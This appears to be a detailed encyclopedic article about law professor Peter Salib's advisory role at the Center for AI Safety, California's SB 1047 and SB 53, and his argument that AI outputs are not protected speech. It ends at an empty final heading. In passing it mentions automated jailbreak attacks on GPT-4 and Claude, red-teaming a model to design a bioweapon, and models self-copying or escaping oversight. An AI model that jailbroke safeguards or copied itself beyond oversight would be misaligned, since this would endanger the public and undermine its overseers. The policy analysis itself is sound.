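# Peter Salib as law and policy advisor to the Center for AI Safety

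## Who Salib is and what the advisory role has involved

Peter N. Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston who studies how law can reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. He is also law and policy advisor to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that works on the same risks. In 2024, CAIS's separate advocacy organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. The same year, Salib published an article arguing that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech leaves lawmakers room for AI safety rules.

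Salib studied philosophy at the University of Chicago until 2011. He planned to do a doctorate, but he doubted that he fitted in and the career prospects looked shaky, according to the University of Chicago Law School's alumni profile *Peter N. Salib, ’16, Assistant Professor of Law*. After two years as a recruiter for a schools organisation, he took a law degree at Chicago, finishing in 2016. He then clerked for Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, spent two years at the law firm Sidley Austin and two more as a fellow at Harvard Law School, and joined the University of Houston in August 2021.

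AI was a side interest at that point. Salib's CV from about 2021 lists articles on prisons, street art, presidential succession and the Texas abortion ban, and one title on AI, *Artificially Intelligent Class Actions*. It also lists a guest lecture in a 2019 Harvard course on the ethics and governance of AI. Baynes, Houston's law dean, evidently thought the interest worth advertising. In *Dean's Note*, which announced the hire, Baynes put artificial intelligence first among Salib's areas of expertise, ahead of constitutional law and economics.

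He now has tenure and an endowed chair at the University of Houston Law Center. According to his faculty biography, he studies what legal institutions can do about "existential and other societal-scale risk" from AI. His favoured idea is "law as an alignment technology", where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people want it to pursue. Salib points out that companies and states also often have goals of their own, and that courts, contracts and penalties give them reasons to behave anyway. He wants to extend that arrangement to powerful AI systems by giving them legal rights and duties. His book on AI rights is forthcoming with Cambridge University Press.

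### The Center for AI Safety

In its review of the year, the Center for AI Safety (2023) divided its work into three pillars: research, field-building and advocacy. The research is mostly technical. In 2023 CAIS worked on automated attacks that got past the safety guardrails of GPT-4, Claude and other leading models. Field-building means drawing more people, from more disciplines, into work on AI safety. Advocacy included CAIS's public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI and its advice to governments, such as technical advice for the UK's AI Safety Summit and a proposed regulatory framework sent to a US federal agency. Dan Hendrycks directed the organisation then and in the year of SB 1047. More recently, CAIS named Devin Kim as president.

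The CAIS Action Fund is legally separate from CAIS. It received $1.6 million from the investor Jaan Tallinn in 2024, according to *Grant to Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Inc*, an entry in Longterm Wiki's grant database. CAIS takes tax-deductible donations, and US law limits how much a charity of that type may lobby, which is the usual reason for keeping a second organisation to back bills. Salib's biographies list him as an advisor to CAIS, not to the Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047.

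### The title and its dates

Salib's title is not in doubt. Houston gives it, and so do three organisations that have hosted or published him: the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), in *Prof Peter N. Salib*; the research group Forethought, in *Peter Salib*; and the online magazine AI Frontiers, in *Peter N. Salib*. The wording hardly varies. Houston and the University of Chicago Law School call him "a" law and policy advisor, which leaves open whether CAIS has others. However, the biographies come from his employer, hosts and publishers, and institutions normally get such texts from the person they describe. CAIS's own review of 2023 covers the one legal event of that year without naming him.

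The earliest use of the advisor title in the press seems to be an interview with the technology news site VentureBeat about the draft of Salib's First Amendment article. The interview dates from about March 2024, because it places an essay that the legal journalist Benjamin Wittes published on 31 March 2023 "almost a year ago", and by 18 March 2024 a post on the legal technology blog eDiscovery Today, *Generative AI and the First Amendment* (2024), had repeated the same warnings from Salib in much the same words. Salib signed the finished article, *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), which followed later that year, as both a Houston professor and "Law and Policy Advisor, Center for AI Safety". He thanked CAIS, among many others, for "comments and support", but did not specify what the support was.

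So Salib took up the role sometime between about 2021, when his CV listed no post at CAIS, and March 2024. Narrowing the range further is hard because he does not always use the title. His biography below an article of 11 March 2024 omits it, even though the article directs readers to him for help from CAIS.

Salib still appears to hold the post. His Houston biography has been updated to include his tenure and chair and puts his time at Forethought in the past tense, but it still describes the CAIS advisory role in the present tense. LawAI also gives him the title, beside a list of publications that runs to October 2026. That is weaker evidence because the biography there is older than the list, since it calls him an assistant professor and has him still at Forethought.

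### Bringing law professors into AI safety

Salib's documented dealings with CAIS begin in August 2023, when it hosted a three-day workshop on law and AI safety at its San Francisco office. CAIS counted 20 legal academics, policy researchers and policymakers at the workshop, while *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024) gives the number as "more than 20". That paper is a research agenda that came out of the meeting, and Salib is one of its eight authors. Specialists in constitutional, contract and administrative law met with philosophers and technical researchers to work out what legal scholarship could contribute. It is unclear whether Salib helped to organise the event or only attended it.

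CAIS surveyed the participants. All the researchers who responded said they left with more research ideas, and 91% found the workshop very useful for meeting collaborators. These figures are weak evidence, partly because CAIS did not publish the number of respondents. If 20 people attended, 91% must mean ten out of eleven respondents; with a few more attendees, it could also mean 20 out of 22. The respondents had also chosen to spend three days on the subject, the host was asking the questions, and almost any decent workshop would give researchers more ideas. What the participants did afterwards is a better test.

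CAIS had already tried something similar with academic philosophers. In 2023 it hosted a dozen of them for seven months, and they produced 21 papers and started three workshops at philosophy conferences. The lawyers had only three days, but some of them formed a consortium of legal academics by the end of the year. In March 2024 eight of them published the agenda in *Lawfare*, a site on law and national security where Salib is now a contributing editor.

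The agenda opens with three propositions that the workshop participants had agreed on. The first is that AI will have profound effects across society, even if people disagree about their exact nature and timing. The second is that AI, alongside its benefits, could cause large-scale harm to "human life, limb, and freedom" through means such as bioterrorism, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and that these risks will probably grow if regulation does not keep up. The third is that lawyers have a distinctive part to play in reducing these risks.

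That last claim needed an argument, since a sceptic could reply that AI safety is an engineering problem. Arbel and colleagues answered that alignment is a new case of what lawyers and economists call the principal-agent problem, in which one party acts on another's behalf but has different interests or knows more, as when managers run a company for its shareholders. Lawyers have long dealt with this problem. They also write rules for complex systems whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, and they know how to combine rules that apply before any harm occurs with liability that follows it. The analogy is limited because much of the law of agency works through human agents' fear of losing money or going to prison, and an AI system may have nothing comparable to lose. Salib's later proposals on AI rights start from roughly this difference.

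Ten background questions follow, and then 54 more under eleven headings that run from international law to tax. One is whether an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model would count as a "taking", for which the Constitution requires the state to pay the owner. Another is whether an agreement among AI developers to pause their work would break antitrust law. The private law questions include whether AI agents should be able to make contracts or form corporations, and whether some autonomous systems should themselves be liable for harm, "as corporations are". The constitutional questions include what limits the First Amendment places on rules about unsafe AI outputs.

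Eight people signed the agenda without dividing the credit, so none of its questions can be attributed to Salib alone. He did have a draft answer to the First Amendment question by the time the agenda appeared, and the private-law questions are close to his later work. The signatories presented the list as the view of a small group that had met once. CAIS hosted the meeting but did not sign the agenda.

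The agenda also contains the clearest evidence of Salib acting on CAIS's behalf. It describes CAIS as "interested in providing such support" to legal scholars whose work needed technical resources, including computing power, and lists Salib as the contact. CAIS did have computing power to offer, having opened a free computing cluster to AI safety researchers in February 2023. By November the cluster had around 200 users on 63 projects, who had produced 32 papers.

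Law professors might need a computing cluster to test how AI models behave, for example whether a system keeps to an agreement it would gain from breaking, though few need one to write an article. Salib has since taken up empirical research on AI behaviour himself. The agenda expressed interest but did not set up a programme with a budget, and neither CAIS nor Salib seems to have reported whether any legal scholar responded.

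The agenda also referred readers to the "newly formed" Center for Law and AI Risk (CLAIR), a network where scholars could try out draft papers and meet others in the field. Houston names Salib as CLAIR's founder and executive co-director. Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama and the agenda's first-named author, is also a co-director, according to LawAI's *Prof Yonathan A. Arbel*. CLAIR is very likely the consortium that CAIS had credited to "a group of attendees" a few months earlier, or grew out of it, though no one involved has explained the connection. If so, CAIS's part was to bring the founders together. Arbel and colleagues treated CLAIR and CAIS as separate institutions, and Salib has a post at each.

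The consortium had also tried to raise money. Around the start of 2024, Hendrycks backed a grant on Manifund to Arbel, Salib and Kevin Frazier, then a law professor at St. Thomas University. Manifund is a website where selected "regrantors" direct donated funds to projects they like. The three wanted to persuade a top law review to hold a symposium on AI safety, with an open call for papers and a meeting for the selected authors. The grant would have paid for flights and hotels, and they hoped that already having the money would make a law review more likely to agree.

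Hendrycks reasoned that a symposium in a leading law review would show law professors that AI safety was a respectable subject, because they build their careers on placing articles in a handful of such journals. His main reservation was that no leading review might want it, in which case the group could spend the money on something else with the same aim, such as a prize competition. Manifund replied that a rush of year-end grants had used up the regrantors' money, and it paid nothing.

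Hendrycks entered "None" under conflicts of interest. If Salib was already advising CAIS, then Hendrycks, its director, was recommending money for a project that his own advisor helped to lead, and some donors would have wanted to know. But Salib may not have held the title yet, or Hendrycks may have thought an advisory tie too slight to mention when the money was for travel, so the entry doesn't show when the role began.

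### What kind of role it was

The biographies give only Salib's title at CAIS. They don't say when he started, whether CAIS pays him or how much time the work takes, and neither he nor CAIS appears to have published any advice he gave the organisation. "Advisor" could mean anything from an occasional phone call to a regular part-time job.

Salib's activities in 2023 and 2024 look mostly like field-building, and little like a lawyer advising a client. He helped write an agenda meant to recruit other law professors, fielded their enquiries about CAIS's computers, started a network for them and sought money for a symposium that would have raised the subject's standing among them. A law professor is better placed to do this than a technical nonprofit because he knows how law reviews choose articles and which colleagues might be interested. Some of this work may not have been for CAIS. An academic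 with his interests might have co-written the agenda and founded CLAIR without a CAIS title, and only in the computing offer was he responsible for something that belonged to CAIS.

Salib's policy work for CAIS is harder to document. CAIS helped him at least once, by giving comments or support for his First Amendment article. Any advice he gave CAIS on what to ask of legislators or how a bill should read would normally be given in private calls and drafts, so its absence from public documents is weak evidence that he gave none.

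## What SB 1047 required and what CAIS did for it

If Salib's advice to CAIS affected any legislation, it was most likely SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, carried the bill through the legislature in 2024, and its text changed a good deal in the process.

### The final bill

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a newly trained AI model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. In June 2024 the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the main compute threshold, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation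 for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figures, but it could not have extended the bill to cheap models, because the dollar figures would have risen only with inflation unless the legislature changed them.

The bill addressed "critical harms", which it defined as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight in ways that would be criminal for a person; and other harms of similar severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

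Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harms, how the tests allowed for later modifications, and when the developer would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full version on request. The shutdown requirement covered only training and the copies the developer controlled, so it did not require a remote kill switch in models that other people had downloaded.

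Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and could not punish employees who took concerns to the state. Cloud companies had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

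The attorney general could sue over any violation, such as a company's failure to write a protocol, and ask a court for an injunction before any harm occurred. The largest fines were available only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that only just met the cost threshold, those limits were $10 million and $30 million.

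### How the text changed

Earlier versions of the bill relied on the developer's own prediction. The Senate Judiciary Committee analysed one version for a hearing on 2 April in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). Under that version, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably ruling out that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, even after outside experts had modified it. A developer that made this determination certified it under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and was exempt from most of the other duties. Other developers had to take precautions, such as a shutdown capability and a safety protocol. By 5 June the bill called this a "limited duty exemption", but the choice was much the same.

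The California Chamber of Commerce correctly objected that developers had to determine what a model could do before training it, although they could not test it until it had been trained. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that the timing was confusing and abolished the exemption, so every developer of a covered model had to write a protocol and assess the risks. The committee also closed a loophole that would have let a developer copy its model onto other machines and treat the copy as an exempt "derivative".

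The August amendments mostly favored industry. They dropped the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division, limited the attorney general's power to seek fines before any harm, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", according to Tech Policy Press. The change of standard mattered because reasonable care concerns a developer's conduct, while the June text made developers vouch for a result. They had to give assurance, though not certainty, that following their protocol would prevent unreasonably dangerous models from being built. California law already held people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care, and under the final bill a court could have compared a developer's protocol with those of its rivals. But the August amendments made the bill stricter on audits by moving their starting date up from 2028 to 2026, according to the bill's history in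 CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024).

### CAIS and the other sponsors

In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that formally backs it and works with the legislator who carries it. SB 1047's three sponsors were the CAIS Action Fund, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group concerned with economic power. In its analysis, the Senate Judiciary Committee listed the Action Fund as the sponsor but attributed the sponsor's argument to "the Center for AI Safety".

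The sponsors had different aims. Economic Security California Action worried that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to the computing power and large models that smaller companies needed. The final bill dropped the rules the group wanted against price discrimination but kept a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. CAIS based its case on catastrophic risk. In the statement CalMatters reproduces, it cited the 2023 warning about extinction and the view of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that developers of anything more capable than GPT-4 now had to check whether it could copy itself or cause a catastrophe.

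CAIS later described the campaign in its newsletter *AISN #45* (2024). It listed more than 70 academic researchers, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies and several large unions among the bill's supporters, and said that over 4,000 people had called the governor's office in September. It also claimed that 77% of California voters supported the bill, but did not identify the poll. Another poll, which supporters and opponents had worded together, found 62% in favour and 25% against, and is probably a better guide to opinion.

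People disagree about how much Hendrycks shaped the bill. Some say he was heavily involved. Others say he had no part in drafting the outline that Wiener published in September 2023, and that he seemed more central than he was because he posted about the bill so often. Both claims come from online arguments in which nobody produced drafts or correspondence. Both could be true, since Hendrycks could have influenced the later text through the Action Fund without helping to draft the outline. The Action Fund had its own counsel, Nathan Calvin, so Salib was not the only lawyer it could turn to.

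### The arguments for and against

Supporters thought the bill required very little of very rich companies. The leading developers had already promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, so supporters reasoned that the law would add little burden if the developers meant it and would protect the public if they didn't. Wiener stressed that the bill would impose duties on a handful of developers and none on the vast majority of startups. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the requirements "the bare minimum" and quoted current and former OpenAI employees who had warned that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. It also quoted the argument that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harm.

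The opponents' best argument was that a developer cannot foresee or block every use of its model. The California Chamber of Commerce said that liability should therefore rest with the user who means to do harm. This matters most for open models, because anyone can download and alter their weights, the numbers set by training that determine what a model outputs. The committee had some sympathy for the argument. It noted that GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, whereas by OpenAI's account a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000. The bill still left the original developer responsible for copies that other people had altered far more heavily than that, and the committee doubted that anyone could guarantee the safety of those copies.

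The move to reasonable care eased this problem but did not remove it. A developer could defend itself by showing that it had acted sensibly, but a cautious company might still have kept its weights private to avoid a lawsuit, and researchers and small firms would have lost a model they could use freely. Supporters could answer that if a few hours of fine-tuning can make a model give weapons advice, its developer ought to hesitate before releasing it.

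The other objections were weaker. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued in the spring that the bill would entrench the largest developers, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Elon Musk, who owned a rival developer, supported it, and Anthropic came to favor it after the August amendments. A coalition of industry associations wanted California to follow federal guidance instead of adding to a patchwork of state rules. That was a fair point while President Biden's executive order on AI was in force, but the order has since been rescinded, so California would have been waiting for a federal system that lost its main support within months. Some critics also objected on free-speech grounds, a question Salib had written about.

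### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill 32–1. The Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August 2024 and the Senate approved it the next day, according to the California Legislature. Tech Policy Press gives the final votes as 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate, while others give 49–15 and 29–9.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, and the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

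Newsom had a point about size, because the cost of training is only a rough guide to danger, but that is an odd reason to have no rule at all. Opponents had mostly complained that the bill required too much, and extending it to small models would have alarmed them more. Regulating by use would not have helped much with the main risk the bill addressed either, since a terrorist who fine-tunes a model to design a pathogen is unlikely to comply with rules on high-risk uses.

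### Salib's part in the bill

There is no good evidence that Salib worked on SB 1047. His title doesn't show that he did, and the Center for AI Safety did not mention him in its newsletter's account of the campaign. The omission is only weak evidence against a role, since the Center named hardly any individuals there and a sponsor would have no particular reason to thank an outside academic for comments on a draft. He may have given such comments, or spoken to legislators or their staff.

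Salib's known contribution is scholarship on the constitutional question, including an article in *Lawfare*. Legislators and sponsors could use it whether or not he had any part in the bill.

### The California report and SB 53

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to help California work out a better approach. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published the result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025. The report lists Salib among 24 reviewers of the March draft, under the University of Houston Law Center and without his CAIS title. He was not one of its writers, and it cites none of his work.

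The final version acknowledged First Amendment challenges to mandatory disclosure, which the draft had not. It is unclear whether Salib influenced this change. The working group also received more than 60 submissions from the public and did not say who had suggested what. The addition fits his subject, but it concedes a constitutional difficulty, which is not the main point of his own work.

Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill. They favoured public disclosure of safety practices, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents. They took a position between Newsom's and Wiener's on the question behind the veto. They thought training compute was a poor measure of risk by itself but a useful first filter, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. They also reported that evidence of risks from weapons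 and loss of control had grown since the veto, partly from the AI companies' own tests.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It leaves out SB 1047's annual audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project. The CAIS Action Fund was not a sponsor, though it may still have supported the bill.

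## Whether the First Amendment stands in the way of AI safety laws

Language models produce text, so a law that limits their output looks like a limit on speech. A court might therefore strike down parts of a bill like SB 1047 under the First Amendment, even if those parts would do a lot of good. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib argued that courts should uphold most well-drafted safety laws because no one with First Amendment rights is speaking when a model answers a question.

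### Why safety laws limit what models produce

Salib started from the engineering problem that developers don't write a model's weights, and nobody understands them well enough to predict what the model will do. Choosing training data carefully doesn't guarantee a safe model either. A regulator therefore can't take the simpler route of requiring safe software and leaving the text alone. It has to wait until the model can produce something, test it, and attach legal consequences to the results. These could range from damages for individual outputs to an order that the developer keep the model private or destroy it.

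Salib also wanted regulators to have a margin of safety, because users keep finding prompts that defeat a model's safety training (known as jailbreaking). If a model refuses to help with nerve gas but readily explains tear gas, a determined user may get it to explain both. He therefore thought regulators should be able to act when a model explains tear gas.

That margin would be hard to defend if outputs were protected speech. A law that regulates speech based on its content normally faces strict scrutiny, which means it must be narrowly drawn to serve a compelling government interest. Salib accepted that a ban on only the deadliest outputs might pass, but one that also covered rat poison might not. Courts could instead apply the test from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), under which the government may punish dangerous speech only if the speaker meant to incite imminent lawbreaking and was likely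 to succeed. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to intend harm, and a safety law that applied only once harm was imminent would be of little use.

Some safety rules regulate the developer's conduct. SB 1047's rules on theft, shutdown and audits, for example, would have applied whatever the model wrote. But the bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the obvious way to assess that risk is to test what the model produces.

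### Who, if anyone, is speaking

The developer is the most plausible speaker. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that video games are protected speech because their designers communicate ideas through them. Salib agreed, and gave the example of *Papers, Please*, in which the player works as a border agent for a totalitarian state. Its designer had a message and built the game to convey it. But the developer of a general-purpose model wants a system that can produce almost any content. ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, about which OpenAI's engineers presumably know nothing, and a model's output may favor Paul McCartney when everyone who built it prefers George Harrison. Some outputs will match the developer's opinions, but only by coincidence.

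Users don't usually speak through a model either, because they ask it for something they don't already have. Salib asked GPT-4 for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo and got one that mentioned cream, which the traditional recipe leaves out. The mistake was plainly not his. If he had then posted the poem as his own, he would have adopted it as his speech, and the First Amendment would have protected it from then on. The laws he had in mind would stop a model from producing certain text but leave people free to publish what they already had.

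Salib didn't deny that the model itself might be a speaker, but he said it had no First Amendment claim because it had no constitutional rights. Foreigners abroad speak and have no such rights either, and a federal appeals court once said that a talking cat had none. The company that owns the model can't supply the missing right. Corporations have speech rights so that people don't lose theirs by incorporating, and a company can't inherit a right that none of its people had.

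### The weaker protection that remains

Salib accepted that two First Amendment interests remained. One belongs to people who want to read what a model writes. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American academics had invited a Belgian Marxist to speak, and the government refused him a visa. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to speak to them, and that a "legitimate and bona fide" reason was enough to override their wish to hear him. Two years later, in *Pell v. Procunier*, it upheld a California rule that kept journalists from interviewing particular prisoners face to face. Salib concluded that when the speaker has no right to speak, the government needs a good reason to restrict listening, but not a compelling one.

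The other interest is in tools for speaking. A loudspeaker isn't speech, but people use it to speak, so courts apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that restrict it. Such a law must serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not burden speech much more than that interest requires. Salib relied on *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Court let a city restrict where adult cinemas could open. The city had to know what the films showed to apply the rule, but it said its aim was to prevent crime. Similarly, a regulator has to read an AI system's output to know whether it would help someone build a weapon, but the regulator's only aim can still be to prevent deaths.

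Not every law would pass these tests. Salib thought that a ban on all outputs about chemistry would be too broad and that rules against false outputs would need careful drafting. He was least confident about rules against racist outputs, because they single out a viewpoint.

### Applying the argument to SB 1047

*AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 7 June 2024) applied this reasoning to the bill while it was before the Assembly. The paper also had to address an objection about model weights. Courts in the 1990s had treated some computer code as speech, so critics said that a law against publishing weights was censorship.

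Salib and colleagues replied that nobody writes or reads weights, unlike ordinary source code. Leading experts had needed months even to begin interpreting a medium-sized model. Under Supreme Court precedent, conduct counts as expression if someone intends to convey a particular message and the audience is likely to understand it. A file of numbers rarely meets either condition. The bill restricted weights because of what they could do, and courts had upheld such restrictions even on source code, which is far more expressive.

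They thought the bill would easily pass intermediate scrutiny. The Court had accepted preventing petty crime and preserving access to television broadcasts as substantial interests, so preventing mass casualties would surely qualify. The bill targeted hazardous capabilities, not opinions. Intermediate scrutiny also doesn't require a law to be the least restrictive option. If a court did find something expressive in the outputs, they expected most of the dangerous ones to fall under existing exceptions, such as the one for speech that forms part of a crime.

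The First Amendment would have barred California from rejecting every developer's safety certification without reading it, or from setting standards it knew nobody could meet in order to keep models off the market. It would also bar a law against models generating criticism of the government.

However, a law might set a standard that nobody can meet yet. Salib and colleagues imagined a rule requiring experts to try to get a new model to design a biological weapon, an exercise called red-teaming. If the model does so, it fails. Because nobody knows how to stop jailbreaking reliably, the developer might be unable to fix the model and have to shelve it for years. Salib and colleagues thought the rule would be constitutional, comparing it to a ban on open fires during a dry year, which is lawful even though protesters can't burn effigies until the ban ends.

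The comparison with a fire ban is right about purpose, since neither rule targets a message. It is less reassuring about the burden on speech, because a fire ban ends when it rains and leaves protesters every other way to protest, while a shelved model might have been far better than the alternatives. The argument also depends on distinguishing a standard set in good faith that can't be met from one that officials deliberately made impossible to meet. A court may find that difficult if the officials don't disclose their reasons.

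The three authors disagreed about whether SB 1047 was good policy and took no position on it. *Lawfare*'s biography of Salib left out his role at CAIS, although he already held it and the CAIS Action Fund was sponsoring the bill. Harvard Law School's *“AI Outputs are Not Protected Speech” with Professor Peter Salib* (2025), which announced a talk on the longer article, included the role. Readers of an article defending the bill against a constitutional attack would have wanted to know about the role, though its omission doesn't weaken the legal argument.

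The article analysed the bill before amendments removed the exemption for models that developers certified as safe. The final version required developers to take reasonable care, a standard they can meet, and its ban on unreasonably risky releases had the same purpose as the earlier rules. The article's argument applies to those provisions at least as well as to the original ones.

Salib's argument about outputs does not cover the duty to publish a safety protocol. Employees write that document, so a law that requires it compels human speech. The argument is therefore little help to SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure rules. In *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), Lyons (2026) expects courts to apply intermediate scrutiny to most such rules, which would give them a fair chance of being upheld.

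### The case against Salib

Like Salib, the critics accept that the law can punish defamation by AI, and they don't claim that a chatbot has rights of its own. They disagree with him over whether speech needs a speaker with rights, how much a listener's interest counts when there is no such speaker, and whether a tool like ChatGPT deserves as much protection as a printing press.

Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, challenged the premise about developers and answered Salib by name. A newspaper publisher hires reporters and sets an editorial direction, and the First Amendment protects the resulting articles even though the publisher doesn't write them or foresee what each will say. An AI company similarly chooses training data, fine-tunes the model and builds in safeguards, often in line with its own ideology. Volokh saw no reason to give the company less protection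 because it uses algorithms instead of staff.

Salib had already answered this objection in his article, arguing that instilling values in a speaker doesn't make you the author of what it says. A mother may teach her child to be kind, and the child may then say that she loves Aunt Jennifer, whom the mother can't stand. This argument is strong for a general-purpose chatbot, whose developer never sees most of what it writes, whereas a newspaper's editors normally read an article before printing it. It is weaker for a model that a political party has tuned to argue for its platform. Volokh is right that such a model reflects somebody's perspective, even if it can also discuss unrelated topics. But SB 1047 was concerned with help in causing mass casualties, and no developer claims that giving such help expresses its views.

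Salib wrote before the Supreme Court decided *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media companies' right to choose which posts to carry. Volokh acknowledged that four justices had since raised doubts that help Salib's side. Justice Barrett asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts. Justice Alito, joined by two others, asked whether decisions that even a model's programmers can't explain are as expressive as human ones. These questions appeared in separate opinions and don't bind lower courts, but they suggest that the developer's claim is weaker than the newspaper analogy implies.

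Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, thought it was a mistake to look for a human speaker. He argued that if wearing an armband can be speech, words that answer a question can be too. He also pointed out that courts protect anonymous and corporate speech without tracing it to a particular person. That is true, but both kinds of speech still come from people. Salib's case of the foreign professor also shows that words can communicate without being protected as the speaker's own speech.

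Listeners' rights are a bigger problem for Salib's argument. Volokh considered them the most likely ground for protecting AI output, since Americans may read foreign propaganda and Aristotle even though neither foreign governments nor the dead have First Amendment rights. Lyons cited *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad. Salib said in a footnote that *Lamont* was mainly about forcing dissidents to identify themselves, because the law in that case made people register to get their mail.

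Salib gave more space to Cass Sunstein's objection that *Kleindienst* was an immigration case with little bearing on listeners in general. He answered with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), another immigration case about a foreign radical. That man was already in the United States, so he had speech rights, and the Court protected him much more strongly. The government also won in *Pell*, which did not involve immigration.

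This is a good answer to Sunstein, but it doesn't settle how broadly the two cases apply. In both, the government restricted face-to-face meetings, but Americans could still read the Belgian's books and prisoners could still write to journalists. A law that stops a model from producing an answer removes the answer, at least from that source. The statute in *Kleindienst* also singled out advocates of communism, so if the case applies in full to AI, it could let the government suppress political views as well as weapons advice. Salib recognized this problem and left open whether a viewpoint-based rule would survive.

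This danger worries Barthold (2026), who argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that treating AI output as speech is clearly better than letting the government decide what models may say. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that without protection for outputs, a government could, for example, bar chatbots from recognising more than two genders. Salib would probably call that law unconstitutional too, but he would have a harder time explaining why.

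The two sides partly agree about users' own speech, since Volokh and Salib both treated AI as a tool for speech. Volokh compared AI programs to cameras, because courts protect people's right to film the police so that they can show others the recording. But Salib thought that tools get intermediate scrutiny, while Volokh grouped AI with the internet and social media, which he regards as fully protected.

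The choice of test may matter less for SB 1047 than for the laws Salib had in mind. The bill covered only critical harms, and a ban that narrow has a reasonable chance of surviving even strict scrutiny, as Salib partly conceded. The test would probably determine whether courts upheld a broader law with a margin of safety, such as one that penalised a model for explaining tear gas.

Branum (2026), in *If AI Outputs Aren’t Speech, Who Has to Prove They’re Human?*, asked how anyone would apply Salib's theory, leaving aside whether it was correct. Suppose a state requires labels on election advocacy written by machines. A campaign volunteer tells an AI agent to promote a candidate, and weeks later the agent is still writing and posting its own messages. Someone has to decide whether the volunteer has adopted them. Software can't decide this, because it can at best tell whether a text looks machine-made,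 and it does that badly. OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023, and researchers found that such tools disproportionately misjudge writing by non-native English speakers.

Branum expects governments and platforms to ask for proof that a real person is behind each account, perhaps with an identity document or an iris scan. This would hurt people who want to speak anonymously, and a verified person could still post text that a model wrote. She thinks courts might allow such requirements. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld age checks for sexual material under intermediate scrutiny because it saw the burden on adults as a side effect of keeping the material from minors. A state could similarly describe human verification as a side effect of regulating unprotected machine text.

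This is a serious objection to a general rule that machine text has no protection. It has little force against SB 1047, because Branum accepts that the problem doesn't arise when a law regulates a known AI provider. Salib mostly defended such laws, and under his theory a person who adopts a text gets full protection for it. But he offered no rule for who bears the burden of proof when nobody can tell where a text came from.

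### What the courts have said

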